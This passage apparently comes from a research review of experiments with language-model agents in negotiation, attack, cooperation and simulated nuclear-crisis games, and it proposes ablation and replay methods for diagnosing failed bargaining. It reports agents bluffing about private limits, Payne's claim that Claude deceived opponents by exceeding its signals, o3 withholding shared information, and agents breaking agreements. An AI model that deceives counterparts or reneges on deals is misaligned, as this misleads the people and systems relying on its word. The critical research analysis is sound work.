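The judge, GPT-5.2, knew both agents' true limits, so it could catch false claims about them. But it also scored some of its own negotiations, and it may be more lenient towards its own way of bargaining. There is no clear sign of this in the scores, since GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as GPT-5.2. Adding a second judge from another developer would be a better check.

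The scale itself is harder to interpret because it combines truthfulness with generosity. An agent that says nothing false and gives nothing away scores only 2. An average near 1 could come from constant half-truths or from a mixture of lies and silence, although the researchers report that outright lies were rare. They also cite, as an example of misleading communication, a seller that called $1.95 a "fair price" when its limit was $1.29, but many people would regard this as ordinary haggling. If the trained agents' words hardly changed, the judge may have lowered their scores partly because their offers were greedy.

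The prompts gave each agent a persona, such as a market vendor or a budget-conscious shopper. A model playing a market vendor may exaggerate its costs because vendors in its training text do so. Because the personas were the same in every condition, they can't easily explain why the uninformed side did better, but they could explain much of the low honesty. Running the same negotiations without personas would show how much. Another condition could tell the agents to make no false statements about their limits, to test whether they bluff anyway.

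### When a deal may not exist

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) drew buyers' and sellers' price limits from overlapping ranges. Five models from 2025 negotiated with each other 15,000 times over second-hand and retail goods, for up to ten rounds each time. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no deal could benefit both. The agents did not know which negotiations these were.

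Where a profitable deal existed, average deal rates ranged from 86 to 98 percent, depending on the model and its role. Bargaining failed more often than in the grocery experiment, but the models and rules also differed, so the overlap may not be the reason. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the others, but it still reached a deal 96 percent of the time because it then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate. These are correlations across five models, and the prompts told all of them to open aggressively and concede slowly.

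Most agents walked away when no profitable deal existed, but GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss in 11.5 percent of such negotiations with an o3 buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues also found that training can raise or lower deal rates. They first trained small models to imitate a stronger one, which roughly doubled the small models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reversed part of the gain in surplus share. A profit motive need not lead to more failed negotiations, since the result depends on what is rewarded and on the partner the agent practises against.

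In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents knew. They told ten newer models that the buyer's value and the seller's cost each lay between 20 and 100. In one condition, the agents also learned that a profitable price existed, and in another they learned both exact figures. Each model played 30 negotiations per condition, all of which had a profitable price.

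With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 70 percent when the agents knew only that a deal was possible to 93 percent when they knew the figures. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rose from 80 to 100 percent. Private information therefore seems to have prevented some deals.

The extra deals came with very unequal terms. Scores for each agreement range from 0, where one side takes everything, to 1 for an equal split. GPT-5.1's average fell from 0.84, which corresponds to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, or about 94–6. Grok 4.7 sellers took 99 percent of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17 percent when the buyer did. Fearon's model predicts a similar result when one side can make a demand and knows the other's limit. People often refuse such offers in the ultimatum game, but these agents accepted them.

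Disclosure had the opposite effect in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. When the agents knew everyone's figures, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so offers often fell below asking prices. Claude Opus 5.5 realized 95 percent of the possible gains when the agents knew only how the others ranked, and 64 percent when they knew the exact figures. Nothing was hidden in the second case, so these failures look like miscoordination between agents that each expected the other side to give way.

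### When delay is costly

These agents could not attack each other, and delay did not hurt them until the last round. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes an experiment that penalizes delay. A manufacturer and a retailer negotiate the quantity of a product and the total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). A retailer with high demand has reason to pretend that demand is low, so that the manufacturer asks for less.

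Each agent has a patience figure, which multiplies its profit once for every round of delay. At 0.9, a profit of $1,000 agreed in the third round counts as $810, and at 0.4 it counts as $160. The main experiment combined two levels of demand, two choices of who made the first offer and four pairs of patience figures. Nine models played each of the 16 combinations 15 times, for 2,160 negotiations.

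Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side acts optimally and learns correctly from the other's offers. In that equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds. They realized 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before losses from delay. After those losses they kept 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent in the equilibrium. The loss ranged from 25 to 39 percent across the four pairs of patience figures, although the abstract gives a range of 21 to 34 percent. Failed deals alone eliminated only about 1 percent of the surplus.

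Bluffing probably explains little of this delay. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in an average of 14 percent of their turns, according to a classification of the agents' reasoning. When buyers made the first offer, they usually revealed their demand by asking for about 78 units if it was high and 42 if it was low. Those negotiations still took 2.97 rounds on average, almost the same as the 2.99 rounds when the seller made the first offer.

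The agents responded somewhat to the cost of delay, even though it was only a number in the prompt. When the researchers removed it, comparable negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. Buyers took 71 percent of the surplus when the seller was more impatient and 40 percent when the buyer was, while the equilibrium predicts 91 and 13 percent. The experimental design explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation.

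The strongest models always reached a deal and never accepted a contract that lost them money, while the weakest group agreed to one that left at least one side worse off in 19 percent of negotiations. The terms also varied by developer. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

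In another version, the agents could exchange only numbers, and failures rose from 1.1 to 3.6 percent. This suggests that misleading talk was not a major cause of breakdown, since the agents could no longer mislead each other in words. The students in Abbink and colleagues' study also fought less after they had talked, even though nothing they said was binding.

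## Language-model agents that can attack, promise or sign contracts

The worst thing agents bargaining over rice could do to each other was refuse to trade. Other experiments let language models attack each other or make binding commitments not to.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin has two copies of a model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes in the same order as the gunslingers did, without putting numbers on them. From best to worst, they are attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

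Every game stops after 10 periods, but the agents know this in only one version. Another version adds a third agent, and another lets the agents post public messages, which they can read from the next period on. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the share that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known last period | Public messages |
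|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because any of the three can start one. If the agents had chosen independently and attacked as often as in the basic game, the overall rate of war would have risen from 65 to about 71 percent. Most of the remaining increase came from Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game.

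### What the messages changed

The public messages are cheap talk, so they don't change the payoffs. The fall from 65 to 42.5 percent therefore suggests that some of the fighting in the basic game came from mistrust or miscoordination, since an agent determined to exploit or harm the other would have had no reason to hold back. Chupilkin does not report this result; it is an inference from the design.

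Chupilkin's explanation is that the messages helped agents build trust, but nearly all the wars began before any agent could have read a message. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages. What the agents wrote therefore can't explain the difference. They may have held back because they expected the channel to make cooperation easier later, or because the mere mention of public messages made cooperation seem called for. Telling agents that only the experimenter would read their messages would help to separate these explanations.

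The prompt also leaves unclear whether payoffs add up from one period to the next, which determines what a rational agent should do. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the agents receive a payoff only once, when the game ends, attacking is always better. If they receive one every period, three peaceful periods bring 9 and a successful surprise attack at the start brings only 4. An agent that trusts the other should then wait, and a first-period attack is a failure of trust that leaves the attacker with less.

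The same ambiguity affects the games with a known last period. Chupilkin attributes their 100 percent war rate to backward induction: both agents will attack in period 10, so neither has a reason to wait in period 9, and so on back to the start. This argument fails if payoffs add up across periods. Waiting in period 9 brings 3 and the mutual attack in period 10 brings another 2, for a total of 5, while attacking in period 9 brings only 4. Yet 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1 and only one in period 10. Either the models played as if there were a single payoff, or they applied a familiar argument to a game it doesn't fit.

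Neither agent in these games can offer the other a share of anything, so the games can't test why bargaining over a prize breaks down. They can still show whether agents refrain from attacks that leave both worse off.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models cooperate when the rules give them a selfish reason to. They used four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, although all do better if everyone cooperates. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points, and they added one of four mechanisms:

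- Repetition: the same two players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. If each cooperates until the other defects, both can expect 10 points over an average of five rounds. Defecting at the start brings 3, then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
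- Mediation: players can hand their move to a mediator that follows a public rule, such as cooperating if both have delegated and defecting otherwise. Delegating is then never worse than defecting alone.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2, it ends up with 1 and the partner with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does.

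The software enforced only mediation and contracts, by carrying out the mediator's rule and the payments. With repetition or reputation, the players had to punish defectors themselves. The models had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts, and they could decline to use the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues summarize the results as earnings instead of rates of cooperation. Earnings are scaled so that a player scores 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The table gives averages over the four games, with every model playing every other.

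| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
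| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model cooperated more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned the least because it cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models nearly always defected. Gemini scored above 1 with contracts because contract payments can give one player more than it would earn if everyone cooperated.

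The rise from 0.07 to 0.70 with mediation is good evidence of a commitment problem. The mediator adds no money to the game, and a model that wanted to harm its partner could have refused to delegate. Contracts worked even better, but they also change what each player earns. Drafting an agreement may itself encourage cooperation. An unenforced contract would have been a useful comparison, but it was not among the four mechanisms.

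Enforcement didn't remove every failure. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. Some models also proposed poor rules or failed to use good ones. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the best choice and then acted at random to "stay unpredictable", an error that a better enforcer would not correct.

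The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The average score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any mechanism. Repetition can therefore work about as well as enforcement once the lower-earning models have largely disappeared. In these games the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round, whereas in Chupilkin's the first attack ends the game.

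Reputation did much less to promote cooperation, and it did even less when the models saw more of the record. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Agents have little incentive to keep a good reputation if others don't reward it.

### Learning to commit

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, used reinforcement learning to train agents on each game, rather than using language models. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

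In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, the same agents learned to defect. The payoffs were the same both times, so the difference came from whether the deal was binding.

Not every kind of agent cooperated when it could make binding deals. In one comparison method, agents could agree to pay each other, much as in CoopEval, but they failed to find a contract that both would accept, and they defected. Zhu and colleagues also tried to help their agents find good proposals by penalizing those that would leave any agent worse off than no deal.

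Another of their games resembles a dispute over an indivisible prize. If only one agent yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. No deal covering a single round benefits both, but if they take turns yielding, each gains 1 every two rounds. The agents learned to alternate once they could commit to several rounds at a time. Without such a commitment, the agent that benefited first would have no reason to yield in the next round.

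### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announce what they intend to do and privately choose what they will actually do. They pick from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Neither sees the other's announcement until the next turn.

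Payne gives each option a value between −95 and 1000, which the models don't see. He counts an action as matching the signal if their values are within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

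Claude's actions below 200 points matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Its actions exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time between 200 and 500 points, and 60 percent of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when the stakes were low and deceived its opponent when they were high.

The scale could produce part of this pattern. Most conventional options are only 10 points apart, so a model can announce limited sanctions, carry out air strikes and still count as honest. Between 175 and 950, every step up is more than 50 points, so acting even one step above the signal counts as exceeding it. Grouping turns by the action taken adds to the effect, because the most aggressive actions are also more likely to exceed what the model had announced.

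One of Payne's examples of deception seems to be an accident. After a long period of restraint, GPT-5.2 signals a nuclear campaign worth 725 points and then chooses exactly that. The simulation sometimes escalates nuclear actions at random, and here it raises the action to 1000. The opponent couldn't have seen the announcement in time anyway.

### What stated reasoning can show

Language models can write out whether fear, greed or spite made them attack, but they may write this explanation after choosing. In Chupilkin's games, the prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that keeps to this order explains a choice it has already written down. Payne's models assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then choose, using the output of each step in the next.

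Payne's procedure rules out explanations invented after the choice, but it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice. In games without a deadline, Payne notes, GPT-5.2 often described its position as deteriorating and still chose restraint.

Much of what the models wrote about credibility also came from the prompts. Each model had to rate its opponent's credibility every turn, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down would bring a cascade of challenges. When Claude writes "I cannot afford to appear weak", it may be repeating its briefing. Payne also quotes a passage that he says shows Claude acknowledging its strategy of exceeding its signals. In that passage, Claude gives the explanation the prompt required, of why it is going further than it expects its opponent to go, and does not mention its own signal.

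Stated reasons are therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof of motive. They can reveal that a model misunderstood the rules, and they show which considerations it had available when it chose. An experimenter could test whether the reasoning affects the action by editing the model's assessment before it acts, for instance by changing "the opponent is bluffing" to "the opponent will follow through". If the action doesn't change when the assessment does, that part of the reasoning probably had little influence.

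### A game that rewards escalation

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming", but the rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to how much further it goes, and a large enough lead wins the game. A game can end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement, so these games can't show models failing to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred.

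The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both sides read in the prompt that hesitation means annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that launches a nuclear strike after reading this may just be following its instructions.

Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same framing, so the framing can't have determined what they did. The shared framing can't explain the differences between the models, but it could still have made all three more aggressive. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with stories, such as an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same payoffs with these stories and then with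 neutral labels, like those Abbink and colleagues used, would show how much of the escalation comes from the story.

### Agents deployed in the real world

None of these experiments involved agents working for real users. The Hugging Face break-in affected real systems, but it did not involve bargaining.

If two deployed agents blocked or damaged each other's work, an outside investigator would need to know what each was trying to achieve, whether each had noticed the other, and whether some arrangement would have suited both. For example, two coding agents that keep overwriting the same file may be competing for it, or each may be repairing what looks like a fault. Without records that settle these points, the investigator can't conclude from a report of damage that bargaining failed, let alone that the agents were hostile.

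## Finding the cause by removing it

In an ablation, an experimenter removes one suspected cause of a failure at a time and checks whether the failure stops. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the experimenter can run the same two agents hundreds of times and change a single rule. No published experiment with AI agents appears to test every combination of hidden information, missing enforcement and indivisibility, so the full design is a proposal based on the theory, although researchers have tested parts of it.

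### One game with three switches

Suppose two agents both want a server that is worth 100 credits. A makes one final demand, and if B refuses, they fight. Each has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs A 10 credits and B between 0 and 40. Three features could each prevent a deal, and the experimenter has a switch for each:

- Information: B's cost of fighting is secret, or the software shows A the true figure.
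- Enforcement: either agent can break a deal with a surprise attack that wins 90 percent of the time, or the software blocks attacks once both have signed.
- Divisibility: one agent gets the whole server and the other gets nothing, or the one that runs it can pay the other out of its earnings. In this second setting they can also draw lots.

The payoffs must make some deal better for both sides than fighting. In the war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), a binding peace earned each side 1 point and a victory earned 3, and the models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals. If losing earns nothing, two equally matched sides can each expect 1.5 points from fighting to the end. Refusing peace was then the better choice for both, so it was not a failure of bargaining.

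In the server game, selfish agents that calculate correctly would always reach a deal if the experimenter removed all three obstacles. If only B's cost stayed secret, they would fight 37.5 percent of the time, as in the earlier example with the same costs. In the other six combinations they would always fight. Real agents may behave differently, as Abbink and colleagues' students did, so the experimenter has to find out which obstacles stop a given pair from reaching a deal. The table shows what should happen if only one obstacle stops them.

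| Information | Enforcement | Prize | Only secrets matter | Only broken promises matter | Only indivisibility matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | None | Whole | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Disclosed | None | Whole | Deal | Fight | Fight |
| Secret | Binding | Whole | Fight | Deal | Fight |
| Disclosed | Binding | Whole | Deal | Deal | Fight |
| Secret | None | Payments or lottery | Fight | Fight | Deal by payment only |
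| Disclosed | None | Payments or lottery | Deal | Fight | Deal by payment only |
| Secret | Binding | Payments or lottery | Fight | Deal | Deal |
| Disclosed | Binding | Payments or lottery | Deal | Deal | Deal |

As in the earlier coin-toss example, a lottery should help only when the software enforces the result. Regular payments can work without enforcement if a surprise attack brings no advantage. The experimenter should therefore test payments and lotteries separately.

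### Causes that no switch removes

Spite, error, miscoordination and agency slack could cause fights in any of the eight combinations. Once the three obstacles are removed, the experimenter can test for these causes one at a time.

Errors should become rarer if the agents first pass a quiz on the rules and the screen shows each agent what it would earn from every offer. Miscoordination can occur when both agents name their demands at once, and it should fall when a mediator asks both to accept or reject a single proposal. Agency slack should fall when each agent bears its owner's full losses and gets no separate bonus for winning.

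Spiteful agents should do less harm when it costs them more. Under the earlier formula, two equally spiteful agents have no deal they would both accept only if each would give up one credit to destroy one of the other's. If both refuse to pay 50 credits to destroy 100, they are less spiteful than that, so spite alone can't explain why they keep fighting after all three obstacles are gone.

Failure in a game where the agents' interests coincide does not always show a lack of coordination ability. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found that some models fail such games for another reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any failure does show a lack of coordination ability, because the agents have no reason to defect, which would make the game a simpler test.

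In the experiment, ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. In one version, the software sent every request for information, so a shortfall suggested that agents were not sharing. In another, the software answered every request, so a shortfall suggested that agents could not do the work. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the maximum.

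| Model | No automation | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |

o3 could do the work but often failed to share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but struggled with the work. This doesn't make o3 spiteful. Its private notes described information as a bargaining chip, so it may have been trying to trade.

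The other two models are harder to diagnose. o3-mini did much worse when the software sent requests for it. Automating a task should not make it harder, so the automation must have changed something else, perhaps by flooding the agents with requests. GPT-5-mini seemed to be withholding information, and a small bonus for sharing raised its output by 75 percent. But step-by-step instructions, intended mainly for models that struggled with the work, raised it by 99 percent. Those instructions also told agents to answer requests, so they could have corrected either withholding or difficulty with the work.

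### Enforcement and information, tested separately

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a buyer could escape a contract. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer had an option to purchase it for $15,000. In one version, the buyer could purchase the product only by using the option. In the other, the buyer could let the option lapse and propose a new price, and a seller that had already spent the money would accept almost any price.

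The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games of the first version and in none of the 288 games of the second. In the second version, the buyer paid almost nothing for the unadapted product. Each side would have earned about $2,000 more with a guaranteed price of $10,000 for the adapted one, but they missed that deal because the buyer couldn't commit to the price. People in a similar experiment responded less sharply, with sellers investing in 91 and 67 percent of pairs, respectively.

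In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested disclosure instead. Two agents talked and then drew on a shared pool of resources for their own projects. If together they took more than the pool contained, neither earned anything. When the researchers showed both agents all the projects, these failures fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent of rounds. The share of rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement, as measured by an AI judge, barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. All the models could solve these allocation problems alone, so neither hidden information nor weak arithmetic explains most of the remaining failures.

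Some agents abandoned a plan once they noticed a more profitable one. Others worked out a new allocation as if they had forgotten the plan they had just proposed. Binding agreements would prevent both, so a drop in failures under enforcement would not prove there had been a commitment problem. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter could remind each agent of its promise just before it acts, without enforcing the promise. A reminder should help a forgetful agent more than one that is tempted to cheat.

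### A worked diagnosis with invented data

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of games that ended in a fight for three fictional pairs of agents. Each pair played 100 games in every combination.

| Information | Enforcement | Prize | Pair P | Pair Q | Pair R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | None | Whole | 31 | 61 | 42 |
| Disclosed | None | Whole | 9 | 58 | 40 |
| Secret | Binding | Whole | 29 | 57 | 43 |
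| Disclosed | Binding | Whole | 11 | 12 | 41 |
| Secret | None | Payments or lottery | 30 | 60 | 39 |
| Disclosed | None | Payments or lottery | 10 | 59 | 38 |
| Secret | Binding | Payments or lottery | 28 | 55 | 42 |
| Disclosed | Binding | Payments or lottery | 8 | 10 | 40 |

Disclosure lowers Pair P's rate from about 30 to about 10 percent whatever the other settings, which points to private information.

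No switch makes much difference to Pair R. Suppose further tests, with all three obstacles removed, show that neither agent will pay 10 credits to destroy 100. A quiz and a simpler screen leave the rate at 38 percent, and a mediator's single proposal leaves it at 37. The rate falls to 11 percent when each agent has to bear its owner's full losses, so agency slack is the best explanation.

In pair Q, removing any one obstacle from the setup in the first row leaves the fight rate between 57 and 60 percent, so an experimenter who tried only those three changes would wrongly rule out all three causes. Fights become rare only when the software both discloses B's cost and enforces the deal.

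Secrets and broken promises may each be enough to cause a fight. Quek's experiment with people suggested something similar, since hidden information made no significant difference while power was shifting. Alternatively, the agents may fear only a surprise attack but distrust any contract until they can see the other side's payoffs. The experimenter could tell these explanations apart by removing the advantage of surprise while keeping B's cost secret. Fights should continue if secrets alone can cause them, and should stop if the agents feared only an attack.

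Theorists often identify a commitment problem by ruling out other causes. In the trade-war model of *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), both sides have full information, so if every equilibrium involves war, a commitment problem is the natural explanation. This reasoning is less reliable with language models, because Pair R also fights with full information.

### How many games to run

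To detect a fall in the fight rate from 30 to 10 percent, an experimenter needs about 62 games in each of the two combinations being compared:

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² / 0.2² ≈ 62

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80 percent power). All eight combinations would take 496 games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, each model played 20 games in each version. With 20 games per combination, the chance of detecting the same fall is only about one in three.

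If disclosure has the same effect everywhere, as it does for Pair P, the experimenter can pool the combinations, and 16 games in each are enough. Detecting an interaction takes many more. Suppose disclosure lowers the rate from 30 to 10 percent when deals are binding and has no effect otherwise. Showing that its effect depends on whether deals are binding takes about 142 games in each of four combinations. If the difference were half as large, it would take roughly four times as many.

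Running one prompt repeatedly shows only how the agents respond to that prompt, so games with different stories are more informative than the same number of games with one story. Yao, Yang and colleagues used 96 scenarios from 32 kinds of business and checked whether the results held across them.

### Switches that change more than one thing

Disclosure can reveal unequal payoffs and start an argument about fairness, as it did among Roth's players. To limit this, the software could tell A the smallest share B would accept without telling either agent what the other would earn.

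Disclosure may also correct mistakes. In the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 always knew its own figure, but it tried to accept a deal at a loss in 8 of 90 negotiations when the agents knew least. It never did so when they knew both sides' figures. The software blocked the losing trades and both agents got nothing, so a mistake looked like a failure to agree. Showing each agent its own profit in every condition should remove most of this effect.

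Enforcement gives agents more reason to bluff. An agent that wins good terms by bluffing keeps them if the deal is binding, but may otherwise lose them when the other agent discovers the truth. The experimenter can't remove this effect, because a rational agent should respond this way. The experimenter can only measure the effect of disclosure separately with and without enforcement.

The software should also enforce only agreements that both agents have signed. In the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), each side can pay to bind itself to a demand, and if the two demands are incompatible, the conflict destroys the prize. If the software enforced such one-sided demands, it could cause fights.

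Contracts can confuse weaker models. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues also tried, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. If contracts appear only in the binding condition, this confusion could hide the benefit of enforcement. The agents should therefore fill in the same contract form in every condition, and in half of the conditions the instructions should say that nobody will enforce the contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes a related comparison between formal contracts and agreements in ordinary language.

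### When the wording changes the answer

Language models may respond to a game's description as much as to its payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 percentage points, although it reconstructed the rates from published work and ran no new games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding numerical payoffs to a realistic story made models more self-interested.

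Even the size of the payoffs can matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same factor changed cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative change when it multiplied payoffs by 3 or 10, so an experimenter can't assume either result for a new model.

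The remedy is to use the same set of wordings and scales in all eight combinations and compare results within each wording. Yao, Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of this check, and neither a second wording nor tripled payoffs changed whether sellers invested. To check whether the models were repeating a textbook answer, they also lowered the option price until the buyer would purchase even the unadapted product. Adapting it was then a waste of money, and no seller did so.

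If the diagnosis still depends on the prompt's wording, the experimenter can't give a general diagnosis for that pair of agents. They can report only what causes fights under a particular prompt, preferably the one the agents use in deployment.

### Agents that nearly always agree

The grocery agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study almost always reached a deal, whatever they knew about each other, so there were almost no failures to diagnose. If disclosure halved a failure rate of 2 percent, an experimenter would need about 2,300 games per condition to detect the difference.

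Delay may be a better measure than the number of failed deals. When Liang and Xu's agents could exchange only numbers, the strongest models realized 98.3 percent of the possible gains, before any losses from delay, but took an average of 3.23 rounds. Experimenters can also make agreement harder by allowing fewer rounds or leaving less room for a deal. But agents may fail to agree in the harder game for reasons that don't arise in the easier one, so a diagnosis of the harder game may not apply to both.

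*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses a large set of bargaining games that vary the agents' knowledge, patience and stakes, and whether they can send messages. Games like these could help an experimenter find conditions in which bargaining breaks down often enough to study. The experimenter would still need to add settings for whether agreements are enforced and whether the disputed good can be divided.

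### Replaying a real failure

Even a clear result in the server game would not show why two agents failed to agree on a particular day. Secrets may be enough to prevent agreement in general, but that negotiation may have failed because neither agent believed a promise. If the logs are complete, an investigator can restart the failed negotiation from a saved point and change one feature.

Researchers have developed replay methods mainly to find the step where an agent's task went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo one step many times and measures how the outcomes change, though its tests used synthetic cases with known causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, keeps everything before it and reruns everything after it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for groups of agents, which keeps the history fixed and varies one agent's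 message or action.

CausalFlow counts a step as a cause of failure if at least one replacement turns the failure into success. That standard is too easy to meet when outcomes vary by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning a task without guidance repaired 6.9 percent of failures. At that rate, ten useless replacements would produce at least one success about half the time. The investigator should therefore compare changed replays with a similar number of unchanged ones.

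For a failed sale, the investigator could replay the negotiation from just before the seller's final demand. They would change nothing in one set of replays, show the seller the buyer's true limit in another, and have the platform guarantee delivery in a third. If only the guarantee increases the number of deals, a commitment problem is the most likely cause, provided that a reminder of the promise does not work equally well. The investigator should also run replays with both changes, because two causes could each be enough to prevent a deal, as in one explanation of Pair Q.

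Replays are not always possible. The other agent may belong to a company that will not share its instructions, or its developer may have withdrawn the model. Investigators can substitute a similar agent, but it may behave differently from the original. If the logs are also incomplete, no experiment can establish the cause of that particular failure.
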